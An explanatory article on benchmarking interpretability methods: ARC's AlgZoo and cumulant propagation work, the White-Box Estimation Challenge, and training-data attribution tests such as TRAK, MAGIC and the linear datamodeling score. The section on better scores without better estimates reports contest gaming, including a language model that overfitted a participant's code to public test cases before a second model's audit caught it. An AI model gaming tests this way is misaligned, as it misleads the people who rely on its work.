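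### Surprise accounting and the AlgZoo models

ARC also has a stricter test, *surprise accounting*, which measures surprise in bits. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ has k bits of surprise, so finding that a weight is positive when it was equally likely to be negative adds one bit. The total is the surprise in everything checked for the explanation, plus any surprise that remains in the model's accuracy given those checks. ARC considers a model fully understood when this total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model.

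AlgZoo is a collection of small trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. After reading each number, the network computes

new hidden state = ReLU(A × old hidden state + B × number),

where A and B contain weights and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. A third set of weights turns the final hidden state into a score for each position, and the highest score is the answer. The target quantity is the network's accuracy on numbers drawn from a normal distribution.

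The smallest of these networks has 10 parameters and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, as input. ARC worked out weights that make such a network always correct. These weights give position 0 a score of x₁ − x₀ and position 1 a score of x₀ − x₁. If x₁ is larger, position 0 gets the higher score, which is correct because x₀ is then the second-largest.

Training produced something very close to this. The difference between the trained network's scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and their values depend on which of six regions of the plane the input is in. In four regions, perfect accuracy only requires a particular coefficient to be the larger one. In the other two, it requires the coefficients to be equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. This slightly tilts the boundary between the two answers, so the network gets about 1 input in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 13,000, wrong.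 Measuring the error rate that precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

The surprise adds up as follows:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of 10 weights, and whether 4 of them exceed 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in 4 regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2,048 in 2 regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The calculation is essentially exact, so almost no surprise remains after these checks. ARC considers the network fully understood because it judges that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation needed to make the coefficients nearly equal. That judgement is less well supported than the error rate, since ARC didn't measure the amount of optimisation separately.

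Checking every region is infeasible for deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks for a 32-parameter network that takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. The resulting estimate roughly matched the one from sampling, and ARC considers this network more or less understood.

The next network that ARC studied in depth has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons compute. One stores the largest number before the latest one, and others compare the latest number with a maximum that omits one recent position. These findings inspired a larger hand-built network with 99% accuracy. However, most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the approximation errors build up. ARC couldn't turn its partial description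 of the mechanism into an estimate of accuracy that competed with sampling.

ARC posed this as an open challenge when it published AlgZoo. A method could estimate one network's accuracy correctly by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights many times and averaging the method's squared error over the altered networks.

### Cumulant propagation

Weight analysis has worked better on much larger networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons, in which each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies a function such as ReLU to each result. They drew the weights from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, where n is the width (the number of neurons per layer). Given a particular network's weights, the task is to estimate each output's average over normally distributed inputs.

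Their method, *cumulant propagation*, tracks summary statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The user chooses a maximum order K, and the algorithm then works through the network:

1. Start with the inputs, which have means of 0, variances of 1 and no other non-zero cumulants.
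2. At each matrix multiplication, transform the cumulants with the weights. This step is exact and applies the matrix once to the means, twice to the covariances, and so on.
3. At each activation function, expand the function into polynomials suited to the normal distribution, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones, and drop the higher-order terms.
4. After the last layer, return the means.

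A small example shows how the estimate improves with each order of cumulant. Let the first layer compute z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Both have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6. The next layer computes ReLU(ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)), whose true average is 0.178. Treating the difference inside the outer ReLU as normal and ignoring the covariance gives 0.329. Including the covariance gives 0.227, and adding the fourth-order cumulant gives 0.206 (the third is zero by symmetry). The approximation is still rough because both inner ReLUs output 0 on about 35% of inputs, so the difference is exactly 0 far more often than a normal distribution allows. In a wide network, each neuron sums hundreds of terms, so its distribution is much closer to normal.

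Some neglected terms don't become small as the network gets wider. In a network of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, but a neuron's variance stays about the same size at any width. Wu and colleagues therefore use a separate treatment for terms that involve the same neuron more than once, and for odd K they also track one overall sum from the next order. When they removed these two adjustments, the error stopped falling with width.

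With the adjustments, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Sampling takes about n² runs of about n² operations each to reach an error of about 1/n², or n⁴ operations in total. Tracking covariances takes about n³ operations, the same as multiplying n × n matrices. More generally, the theorem shows that a version that stores higher-order cumulants compactly is faster than sampling by a factor of n for target errors of order 1/n² or smaller.

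The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, independent normal weights, polynomial activation functions, and a target error that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. For less demanding targets, the basic version provably matches sampling. These results leave out constant factors, which can be large in deep networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows at most in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers. At that rate, going from 2 hidden layers to 8 would multiply the error by 64 for K = 3.

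Their experiments used ReLU, which the theorem doesn't cover, and took reference values from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs. At width 256 and for the same number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 layers, they did worse than sampling at K = 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the sampled inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10. The method would compare less favourably on running time, because small operations that barely affect the FLOP count took up most of it.

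Cumulant propagation did particularly well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a 4-layer network with a function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability of exceeding 3. Using as much compute as 5,695 sampled runs, cumulant propagation estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many sampled runs would almost always have included no such event.

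### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these results. The networks have random weights and no bias terms. AIcrowd defines the target as the average value of each final-layer neuron, after ReLU, over normally distributed inputs. Entrants submit a program that takes the weights and returns the estimates, and they may use any method, including sampling.

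| Round | Width | Hidden layers | FLOP budget per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

Each budget allows about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The reference values come from sampling with about 15,000 times as much compute, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). That is roughly a billion runs, so sampling noise in the reference is small compared with the error of an entry within the budget.

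A software library called flopscope counts the operations, so faster hardware gives no advantage. In Phase 1, entrants could also calculate outside the library, but AIcrowd converted that running time into FLOPs at an unfavourable rate. Going over the budget replaced the estimates for that network with zeros. For other entries,

score = mean squared error × max(floor, share of the budget used),

averaged over networks, with lower scores being better. Halving the number of runs doubles sampling's error and halves its cost, so an ordinary sampler gets about the same score at any budget above the floor. To do better, an entry has to get more accuracy out of each operation.

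The floor limits the reward for using very little compute. AIcrowd's overview gives the floor as 0.5, but it must have been lower in Phase 1. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) lists an entry that used 10.95% of its budget and had an error of 1.218 × 10⁻⁶. Its score was the product of those two numbers, 1.334 × 10⁻⁷. The census is a participant's survey of other participants' write-ups, prepared with the help of a language model.

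The prizes for the best scores depend only on a re-run with newly generated networks. The Phase 1 re-run was still in progress when AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) appeared, and Phase 2 submissions closed on 17 October. The results below come from public networks or participants' own tests, so they are provisional.

### Fixed directions and weight analysis at depth 32

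ARC expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. But the Phase 1 networks had 32 layers, far more than cumulant propagation had handled well at width 256, and the methods favoured in the published write-ups run the network.

skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, replaced random inputs with 66,048 fixed directions. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles every output. The average over normal inputs is therefore the average over directions multiplied by the inputs' known average length.

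Any polynomial of degree 5 or less has the same average over the directions as over the whole sphere. In two dimensions, the corners of a regular hexagon have this property. For example, the average of x⁴ is 3/8 over both the unit circle and the six corners, but 1/2 over the four points where the axes cross the circle. A ReLU network is not a polynomial, so some error remains, but it is lower than with random directions.

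On 50 public networks, skye_nygaard's method had a mean squared error of 2.42 × 10⁻⁷, 2.7 times lower than ordinary sampling's 6.47 × 10⁻⁷. The write-up's headline figure of 4.2 is larger because it compares sampling's full error with a score already reduced for unused compute. The method uses the same directions for every network and, apart from an exact formula for the first layer, uses the weights only to run the network, so it is more like sampling than mechanistic estimation.

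An entry by Team Puffi, which jamesrahenry describes, used only the weights and improved on cumulant propagation by approximating the fourth-order cumulants with little compute. Its error was 77% lower than that of the third-order version, but still 7.94 times that of fixed directions on the same test networks. The team did better by using a partial weight analysis to correct the estimates from fixed directions, which lowered the error of those estimates by 17.6%.

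Depth and width both affect the comparison. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, an earlier version of the survey, three successive doublings of depth multiplied the error of third-order cumulant propagation by 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8. jamesrahenry later compared a simple weight-based estimate with as many sampled runs as the same compute allowed, about 512 at width 256. The two had similar errors at depth 32. Sampling became more accurate than the weight-based estimate before 24 layers at width 64, but not until at least 48 layers at width 1,024. The contest allowed enough compute for 65,000 sampled runs instead of 512, but extra compute improves a weight-based method only if the method can track more of the distribution.

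AIcrowd confirmed that variations of sampling tended to do best in Phase 1. It made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation. A Phase 2 win for weight analysis would show that it works on networks of those dimensions, but would not contradict the Phase 1 result.

Combining the two approaches may also work well. If two estimates have independent errors, with mean squared errors of 1 and 3, averaging them with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 gives a mean squared error of 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75, which is 25% lower than that of the better estimate alone. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a Phase 2 entry that averaged a weight-based estimate and a sampled one using these weights. It reports a result 24.85% below its baseline on 100 public networks.

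The best remaining Phase 1 entry in the census had an error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, less than a sixth of skye_nygaard's, but its author had published no description of the method. The write-ups therefore cover only the methods that people chose to describe, and the best method may be quite different.

### Better scores without better estimates

Entrants could improve their contest scores without estimating anything more accurately, even though the contest has an exact target and a precise reference. skye_nygaard did this openly, by multiplying matrices with a scheme that needs 7 block products where the ordinary method needs 8. Applying it at five levels reduces 32,768 products to 16,807. This faster arithmetic is useful but provides no new information about the networks. On 100 development networks, the error stayed at 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ while the share of the budget used fell from 99% to 64%, which improved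 the score by a factor of 1.54.

The same entry returned zeros for every layer except the first and last, because only the last layer counted towards the score. The write-up states this and warns that the entry is a poor estimator of the network's full activity, which readers could not tell from the score alone.

Other gains came from errors in counting operations. According to jamesrahenry, a participant called mliston found an operation for which flopscope sometimes counted only the multiplications and not the additions, which let an entry do roughly twice as many runs. mliston disclosed the error and did not select the affected entry for the prize re-run. Two other entries had scores of 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, far lower than any published technique could explain, and a final rescore removed both from the public board. jamesrahenry found no technical explanation for these scores, so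 they are not evidence of any particular kind of cheating.

Programs can also overfit the public test networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question* (2026), a forum thread, marius_binner pointed to an entry that used the same amount of compute on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. Another participant reported that a language model had fitted its code to the public test cases, and that an audit by a second model had found the problem. The prize re-run should expose entries like these because it uses networks nobody has seen.

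For Phase 2, AIcrowd banned all calculation outside flopscope and limited the remaining running time to 0.4 seconds per network. It also planned to fix reported billing faults and re-evaluate the affected entries before the final selection. These changes make the compute measurement more reliable, but faster arithmetic can still legitimately improve a score, so ARC awards a separate prize for ideas. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour new mechanistic methods over heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and performance optimisation. ARC awards this prize by judgement instead of a formula, which makes it harder to exploit but also makes the decision harder for others to check.

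### From random networks to trained ones

Random networks are useful test cases because anyone can generate fresh ones and their statistics are well understood. However, the networks people want to explain are trained. When ARC announced the contest, it described its research plan as a bet that methods for random networks can be adapted step by step as training changes the weights. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part, which training selected, plus a random part. A good method for random networks would then handle the random part, but finding the structure would still require new methods.

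Cumulant propagation depends on the higher-order terms being small, and training can make them large. ARC studied networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. It did not expect cumulant propagation to work there, because for some output weights the higher-order cumulants are the largest. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the network being trained was no longer random.

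The AlgZoo results also suggest that size is not the main difficulty. Weight analysis beat sampling on random networks with hundreds of thousands of weights, but ARC couldn't match sampling on a trained network with 432 weights. This comparison can't isolate the effect of training, because the networks differ in other ways too. The AlgZoo network has only 16 hidden neurons, too few for approximations that rely on width, and it is recurrent, so it reuses the same weights at every step. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random multilayer perceptrons.

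Real inputs pose a further problem for cumulant propagation, which starts from a formula for the input distribution. Nobody has such a formula for the text that people send to a language model, whereas sampling needs only examples of it. Wu and colleagues list real inputs as an open problem, along with trained, very deep and narrow networks.

A more direct test would train a wide multilayer perceptron with normally distributed inputs and compare both methods at regular intervals during training. The architecture and inputs would stay fixed, so the point at which weight analysis began to perform worse than sampling would show how much training the network can undergo before the approximations in weight analysis become too inaccurate.

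## Tests that retrain the model

The tests described so far change a trained model's inputs or components without retraining it. Training-data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if the model had learned from different data, and researchers get the reference values by retraining the model. If a classifier gives the correct label for a photograph a score of 2.0, and gives it 1.4 when retrained without 50 similar photographs, those 50 photographs together raised the score by 0.6.

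Separately measuring the effect of each example in a dataset of 50,000 would take 50,000 training runs. The main estimators avoid this in different ways.

### Influence functions and TracIn

An influence function estimates the effect of deleting a training example from the slope and curvature of the loss at the end of training. With n training examples and a test example z,

change in output when example i is deleted ≈ (1/n) × g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

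Here gᵢ is the gradient of the training loss on example i, which measures how strongly the example was pulling on the model's weights. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse converts the removal of the example's pull into a shift in the weights, and g(z), the gradient of the output, converts that shift into a change in output. The example's attribution score is this change with its sign reversed.

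The simplest case is a model with one weight, fitted by least squares to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6. The weight is their mean, 3, which we take as the output. H and g(z) are both 1, and gᵢ is the mean minus the deleted number, so the estimated effect of deleting 6 is (3 − 6)/4 = −0.75. The mean of the other three numbers is 2, so the true effect is −1. The estimate is off because the formula takes the effect of slightly reducing how much the example counts in the fit and scales it up proportionally to full deletion. With 1,000 numbers, the error would be about 0.1% of the effect.

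This method needs only one trained model, but H has a row and a column for every weight. For a network with 10 million weights, H has 10¹⁴ entries, so practical versions such as EK-FAC approximate it. The usual derivation also assumes that training finds the unique minimum of the loss. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption unrealistic for deep learning.

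TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the Hessian. It uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

score of example i = sum over checkpoints t of ηₜ × (gradient of the loss on z) · (gradient of the loss on example i),

where ηₜ is the learning rate. One training step on example i lowers the loss on z by roughly ηₜ times this dot product, and the score adds up such reductions. The cost is one gradient per example at each checkpoint. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes TracIn as dropping the curvature term from influence functions. As a result, it ignores how an early step alters the effects of later ones.

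### Datamodels and TRAK

Datamodels, from Ilyas and colleagues in 2022, learn the scores from retraining. The researchers train models on many random subsets of the data and choose the scores that minimise

average over subsets S of (sum of the scores in S − output after training on S)² + λ × (sum of the absolute scores).

The second term pushes the scores of unimportant examples to zero. The method needs no assumption about how training converges, but accurate scores may take tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs.

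Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, looked for similar accuracy at a lower cost. Their method approximates the network by a much simpler model:

1. Compute the gradient of the output for every example, and treat these gradients as the inputs to a logistic regression.
2. Shrink each gradient from millions of numbers to a few thousand by multiplying it by a random matrix.
3. Apply a standard formula for the effect of deleting one example from a logistic regression.
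4. Average the results over several models trained on random subsets, and set small scores to zero.

Before averaging, the score is

φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ),

where φ(z) and φᵢ are the shrunken gradients, Φ stacks those of all the training examples, and pᵢ is the model's probability for the correct label of example i. An example that the model already classifies with near certainty therefore gets a score close to zero. TRAK needs only a handful of trained models, and Park and colleagues found it about as accurate as datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation.

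*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the error from each of TRAK's approximations for models with fewer weights than training examples. The deletion formula adds almost no error. Replacing the network with a linear model adds a lot, but the scores still separate very influential examples from unimportant ones. Shrinking the gradients too far can destroy that separation.

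### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues also proposed the test that most later work uses. They wanted an alternative to inspecting the top-ranked training images by eye, since an image can look similar to the test image without having influenced the prediction. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) of a method on one test example takes four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
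2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the test example.
3. For each subset, add up the method's attribution scores for the examples it contains.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the recorded outputs.

Suppose there are four training examples, A to D, and a method gives them scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2.

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Rank | Output after retraining | Rank |
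|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.8 | 1 | 1.4 | 3 |
| A, C | 0.6 | 2 | 1.9 | 1 |
| B, D | 0.1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| C, D | −0.1 | 4 | 0.9 | 4 |

The rank differences are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the sum of their squares is 6 and the LDS is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The method erred mainly on A and B, which would happen if they were near-duplicates and training on both had little more effect than training on one.

Park and colleagues drew 100 random subsets, each with half of the training data, and trained five models on each subset to average out some of the randomness. They used the same 500 models for all 2,000 test examples and averaged the LDS over those examples.

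### From TRAK to MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, computed the influence function without the usual approximations. They give every training example a weight of 1 in the loss, so that deleting an example means setting its weight to 0. After training the model once, they work backwards through every update to find the exact derivative of the final output with respect to each example's weight. The predicted effect of deletion is still an extrapolation from that derivative. In the example with four numbers, MAGIC would also return −0.75.

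Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. When they deleted a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, which the LDS doesn't measure.

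Other teams have since obtained similar results. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times. MAGIC scored 0.983. SOURCE, which approximates the same backward pass from a few checkpoints, scored 0.387, and EK-FAC scored 0.257. TrackStar, an influence-function method that compresses gradients to handle very large datasets, scored 0.184. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC with 300 retrained models for each share of data removed.

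| Model and training data | Share removed | MAGIC's LDS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.91 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.78 |
| 92-million-parameter language model, short stories | 1% | 0.995 |
| 92-million-parameter language model, short stories | 5% | 0.996 |

The language model was fine-tuned from a fixed pretrained checkpoint on only 2,048 examples, whereas the image classifier was trained from scratch. The shorter run probably kept the language model closer to the region where linear extrapolation works.

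These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2023, because Park and colleagues removed half of the data and averaged over random seeds, while MAGIC's tests removed a few percent and kept the seed fixed. Such choices can change a method's score substantially. On GPT-2 and Wikipedia text, EK-FAC scored 0.257 in Quirke and colleagues' test but 0.464 in a test by Vary and colleagues, who removed half of the data, retrained five times per subset and averaged EK-FAC's scores over ten models. Ilyas and Engstrom scored the old and new methods on the same target, so the progress from 0.25 to 0.96 is still real.

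MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each test example, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 image, MAGIC took 15 minutes, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. For thousands of images, MAGIC is slower, because the running time of TRAK and EK-FAC hardly grows with the number of images.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues reduced this computation by differentiating weighted combinations of many outputs at once. They compared two ways of choosing the combinations, MAGE and SPELL, using 100 backward passes for 500 CIFAR-10 images. MAGE reproduced MAGIC's full table of scores with a relative error of 16% and had an LDS of 0.34. SPELL had a relative error of 78% but an LDS of 0.45, about half of MAGIC's own 0.91. Images with large influences dominate the error, while the LDS weights every image equally and doesn't depend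 on scale.

### Where MAGIC fails

These results all come from small image models or from fine-tuning. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. On an 86-million-parameter model, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 and 0.168 for two seeds. With 12 subsets per seed, neither value could be distinguished from zero.

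The method worked over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took a 152-million-parameter model at four stages of learning arithmetic and attributed only the next 100 steps. They retrained 48 models per stage, and the LDS was at least 0.86 at every stage and at least 0.99 at three of them. On the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 when they used a stretch of 400 steps with smaller batches.

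MAGIC also requires *smooth* training, in which small changes to the data weights have proportionate effects. Many standard training procedures need modification to meet this condition. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned from the data in those steps.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that if training runs long enough and settles into a local minimum, the derivative through training approaches the influence function, except for a component along directions in which the loss is flat. The two sets of predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 on a small problem, estimating the strength of concrete. The gap between MAGIC and EK-FAC on GPT-2 suggests that ordinary fine-tuning stops well short of this limit, although EK-FAC's approximation of the Hessian also contributes.

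### One example or half the data

People usually want to know the effect of a single document or a small group, but the standard LDS removes half of the dataset. In the example with four numbers, deleting 3 and 6 lowers the mean from 3 to 1.5, a change of −1.5, but the influence estimates add up to −0.75. Deleting k of n numbers has a true effect of n/(n − k) times the estimate. This factor is 1.01 for 1% of the data and 2 for half. The LDS would be a perfect 1 in both cases, because the factor is the same for all subsets of one size.

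In a neural network, deleting half of the data can also change the order of the effects. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC's LDS declined as they removed more of the data, up to 20%, and they attribute this to curvature. Deleting 50% is therefore a hard test of an estimator, but a high score on it isn't direct evidence about single deletions.

These tests remove so much data because training runs are noisy. Suppose that deleting one example shifts the average output by 0.01 of the standard deviation between training runs. Measuring that shift with a standard error as large as the shift itself would take 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without. Earlier studies reported that influence functions fail to predict the effects of single deletions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy", because so weak a signal should produce a low correlation even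 if the estimates were good.

### Which training run to explain

Spearman's formula can correct the LDS for this noise. Using it with two runs per subset, Vary and colleagues reproduced the usual five-run LDS with two to five times fewer training runs. When they also corrected the small-sample bias, 32 subsets gave the same accuracy as 96 without that correction. Their public collections of retrained models include 12,000 image classifiers (300 subsets with 40 seeds each).

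Ilyas and Engstrom instead remove the noise by fixing the random seed, so that only the data can change the result. They aim to predict how one particular model would have turned out with different training data, which is the right question for someone investigating that model's behaviour. They point out that a perfect method for single models would also solve the original problem, because its predictions could be averaged over many seeds.

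Estimating that average may take many runs. Lee and colleagues compared scores for the same blocks of text across different seeds, batch sizes and optimizers, and found rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. If the differences between runs behave like independent noise, then even with a correlation of 0.09, the average of ten runs would correlate only about 0.7 with the average over all runs. A developer who used one run's scores to clean the data for the next run would gain almost nothing from ranking individual blocks. Patterns across whole types of data, however, did carry over between runs.

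Mlodozeniec and colleagues take a third position and treat the whole distribution of outputs across training runs as the target. An example's influence is the difference between the distributions with and without it, and researchers must choose how to measure that difference. Comparing the means gives the usual target, so the ordinary LDS is a special case. Comparing the variances, or measuring the distance between the distributions, can identify different examples as influential. In a simple curve-fitting problem, deleting one point shifted the average prediction most, while deleting its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also picked handwritten digits whose deletion was predicted to reduce the variance, and retraining confirmed the reduction.

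This approach treats part of the noise as something to explain, which is useful to a developer who wants training to be repeatable. The reference values take more training runs to estimate, however, because they require a variance for each subset rather than a mean.

### When examples interact

The LDS adds up individual scores, so it can't reward a method for capturing how examples interact. In the table with four examples, no set of scores could have produced the right order. The subsets {A, C} and {B, D} together contain every example once, as do {A, B} and {C, D}, so both pairs have the same total score. If {A, C} has the highest sum, {B, D} must have the lowest, but retraining on {B, D} gave the second-highest output. Without ties, 0.4 is the highest LDS that any set of scores can reach on these outputs.

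Lee and colleagues' arithmetic data provide a more realistic case. Worked examples were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and their average score was close to zero. Yet when the researchers deleted all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. The scores described short stretches of training and the deletion experiment covered eight passes through the data, so the results don't contradict each other. But anyone who added up the scores would have badly underestimated how much the model needed this type of data. Part of the effect may be due to format, because the test problems looked like the worked examples.

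*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes the related problem that choosing the most influential group by taking the highest individual scores ignores interactions between examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) fits models that predict the outcome for a whole subset, including joint effects. The LDS can't distinguish two such models if they imply the same individual scores but make different predictions for subsets. The paper therefore also correlates the subset predictions directly with the retrained models' outputs. This seems the right fix, since it keeps retraining as the target and drops only the requirement that predictions be sums of individual scores. However, the paper's experiments divide the data into only 8 or 12 groups, and the number of possible interactions grows very quickly with the number of groups.

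The additive score is still common even where interactions are likely. *RL-IF* (2026) applies it to simulated robots that learn by trial and error, using 100 random subsets of 4,096 recorded steps. The paper acknowledges that the test assumes influence is roughly additive.

### Models too large to retrain

Retraining a frontier language model hundreds of times to score an attribution method is impractical. One substitute is the *tail-patch score*, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It measures how much the probability of the target text rises after the finished model is trained for one more step on the examples that a method ranks highest. *LoRIF* (2026) compared this score with the LDS from 100 half-size subsets and found that the two scores rose together across methods, except for one that compares internal representations. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional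 Gradient Optimization* (2026) checked a version of the tail-patch score by retraining without the top 20, 50 or 100 examples, but for only four test samples.

The tail-patch score measures the effect of seeing an example once more at the end of training, which is different from the effect of never having seen it. It may also favour methods that rank examples by the dot product of two gradients at the final checkpoint, because that dot product directly estimates the effect of one more step. But in Lee and colleagues' retraining tests, a dot product at a single checkpoint had an LDS near zero.

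A few retraining runs can still test a method's main conclusion. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on biosecurity-related text and used MAGIC to score each token. Retraining without the 10% of tokens MAGIC ranked most influential raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This is good evidence that the top of the ranking was useful, but it barely tests the order or size of the other scores.

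Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, replace retraining on random subsets with three practical tasks for language models:

- *Selecting training data.* A method chooses data, and the benchmark trains a model on the selection. For pretraining, it does this for only 200 steps, starting from a saved checkpoint.
- *Filtering toxic data.* A method must find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. A harder version adds safe refusals that resemble the unsafe examples.
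- *Tracing facts.* A method must find the training documents that support a statement. Paraphrasing prevents it from succeeding by matching words.

No method did best on all three tasks, and simple alternatives, such as a language model that classifies text as toxic, sometimes matched or beat attribution. Most methods did much worse at filtering once the safe refusals were included. These results don't show that the methods estimate retraining effects badly, because finding toxic text is different from finding the text that changed the model, and a classifier can find toxic text without any information about its effect on the model.

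*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) introduces a benchmark that trains models on invented facts, so only the documents stating a fact can be its source. The benchmark keeps the training procedure fixed and changes one property of the documents at a time, which should make it easier to see why a method fails.

### Whether the shared target helped

Retraining tests have settled questions that would otherwise have stayed open. Three teams measured MAGIC against similar retraining targets and got similar results. The same test showed that MAGIC fails on full training runs, even though its scores looked normal once Lee and colleagues had removed the overflow. Researchers who judged attributions by whether the top examples looked relevant might have accepted those scores.

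It's harder to show that the target caused the progress. MAGIC depends on an algorithm for differentiating through training that Engstrom and colleagues had developed to optimise training, so the main advance may have come from better computation, regardless of what the field had agreed to measure. Researchers also changed the share of data they removed and how they treated seeds, so a trend across papers is unreliable. Testing methods from each year on the same retrained models would give a cleaner comparison, and Vary and colleagues' public collections now make this possible for half-size subsets.

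Better estimates would also have to lead to better decisions. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues for judging attribution by its usefulness in choosing pretraining data. A method could reach an LDS of 0.98 on one training run without helping to choose data for the next. DATE-LM can't yet show whether better estimates lead to better choices, because it did not evaluate MAGIC. The missing experiment would score the same methods on the same models by both the LDS and the practical tasks, to check whether the methods that predict retraining better also select better data.

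## Tests with a built-in answer

Researchers can get a reference value by planting the answer in the data, the model or the test inputs, which takes less compute than retraining a model hundreds of times. But the planted answer is wrong if the model solves its task differently from how its makers intended.

### Images with known relevant pixels

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, generated images of 64 × 64 pixels that contain T-shaped or L-shaped tetrominoes (shapes made of four blocks, as in the game Tetris) on a noisy background. A model has to assign each image one of two labels, in four versions of the task:

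- *Linear*: one label has a T near the top left, and the other has an L near the bottom right.
- *Multiplicative*: the positions are the same, but the shape multiplies the background instead of being added to it.
- *Moving*: the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations.
- *XOR*: both shapes appear in every image, each either added to the background or subtracted from it, and the label depends on whether the two signs match.

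The planted answer is the set of pixels the shapes cover. For the linear and multiplicative tasks, it includes both positions, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L.

Clark and colleagues trained a linear model, a multilayer perceptron and a convolutional network, and compared 16 attribution methods on images that the models classified correctly. One of their measures, importance mass accuracy, is the share of total attribution that falls on planted pixels. In the XOR task, the shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels before blurring, so a method that gave every pixel the same attribution would score about 12.5%. The measure doesn't penalise omissions, so a method that put all its attribution on one planted pixel would get a perfect score.

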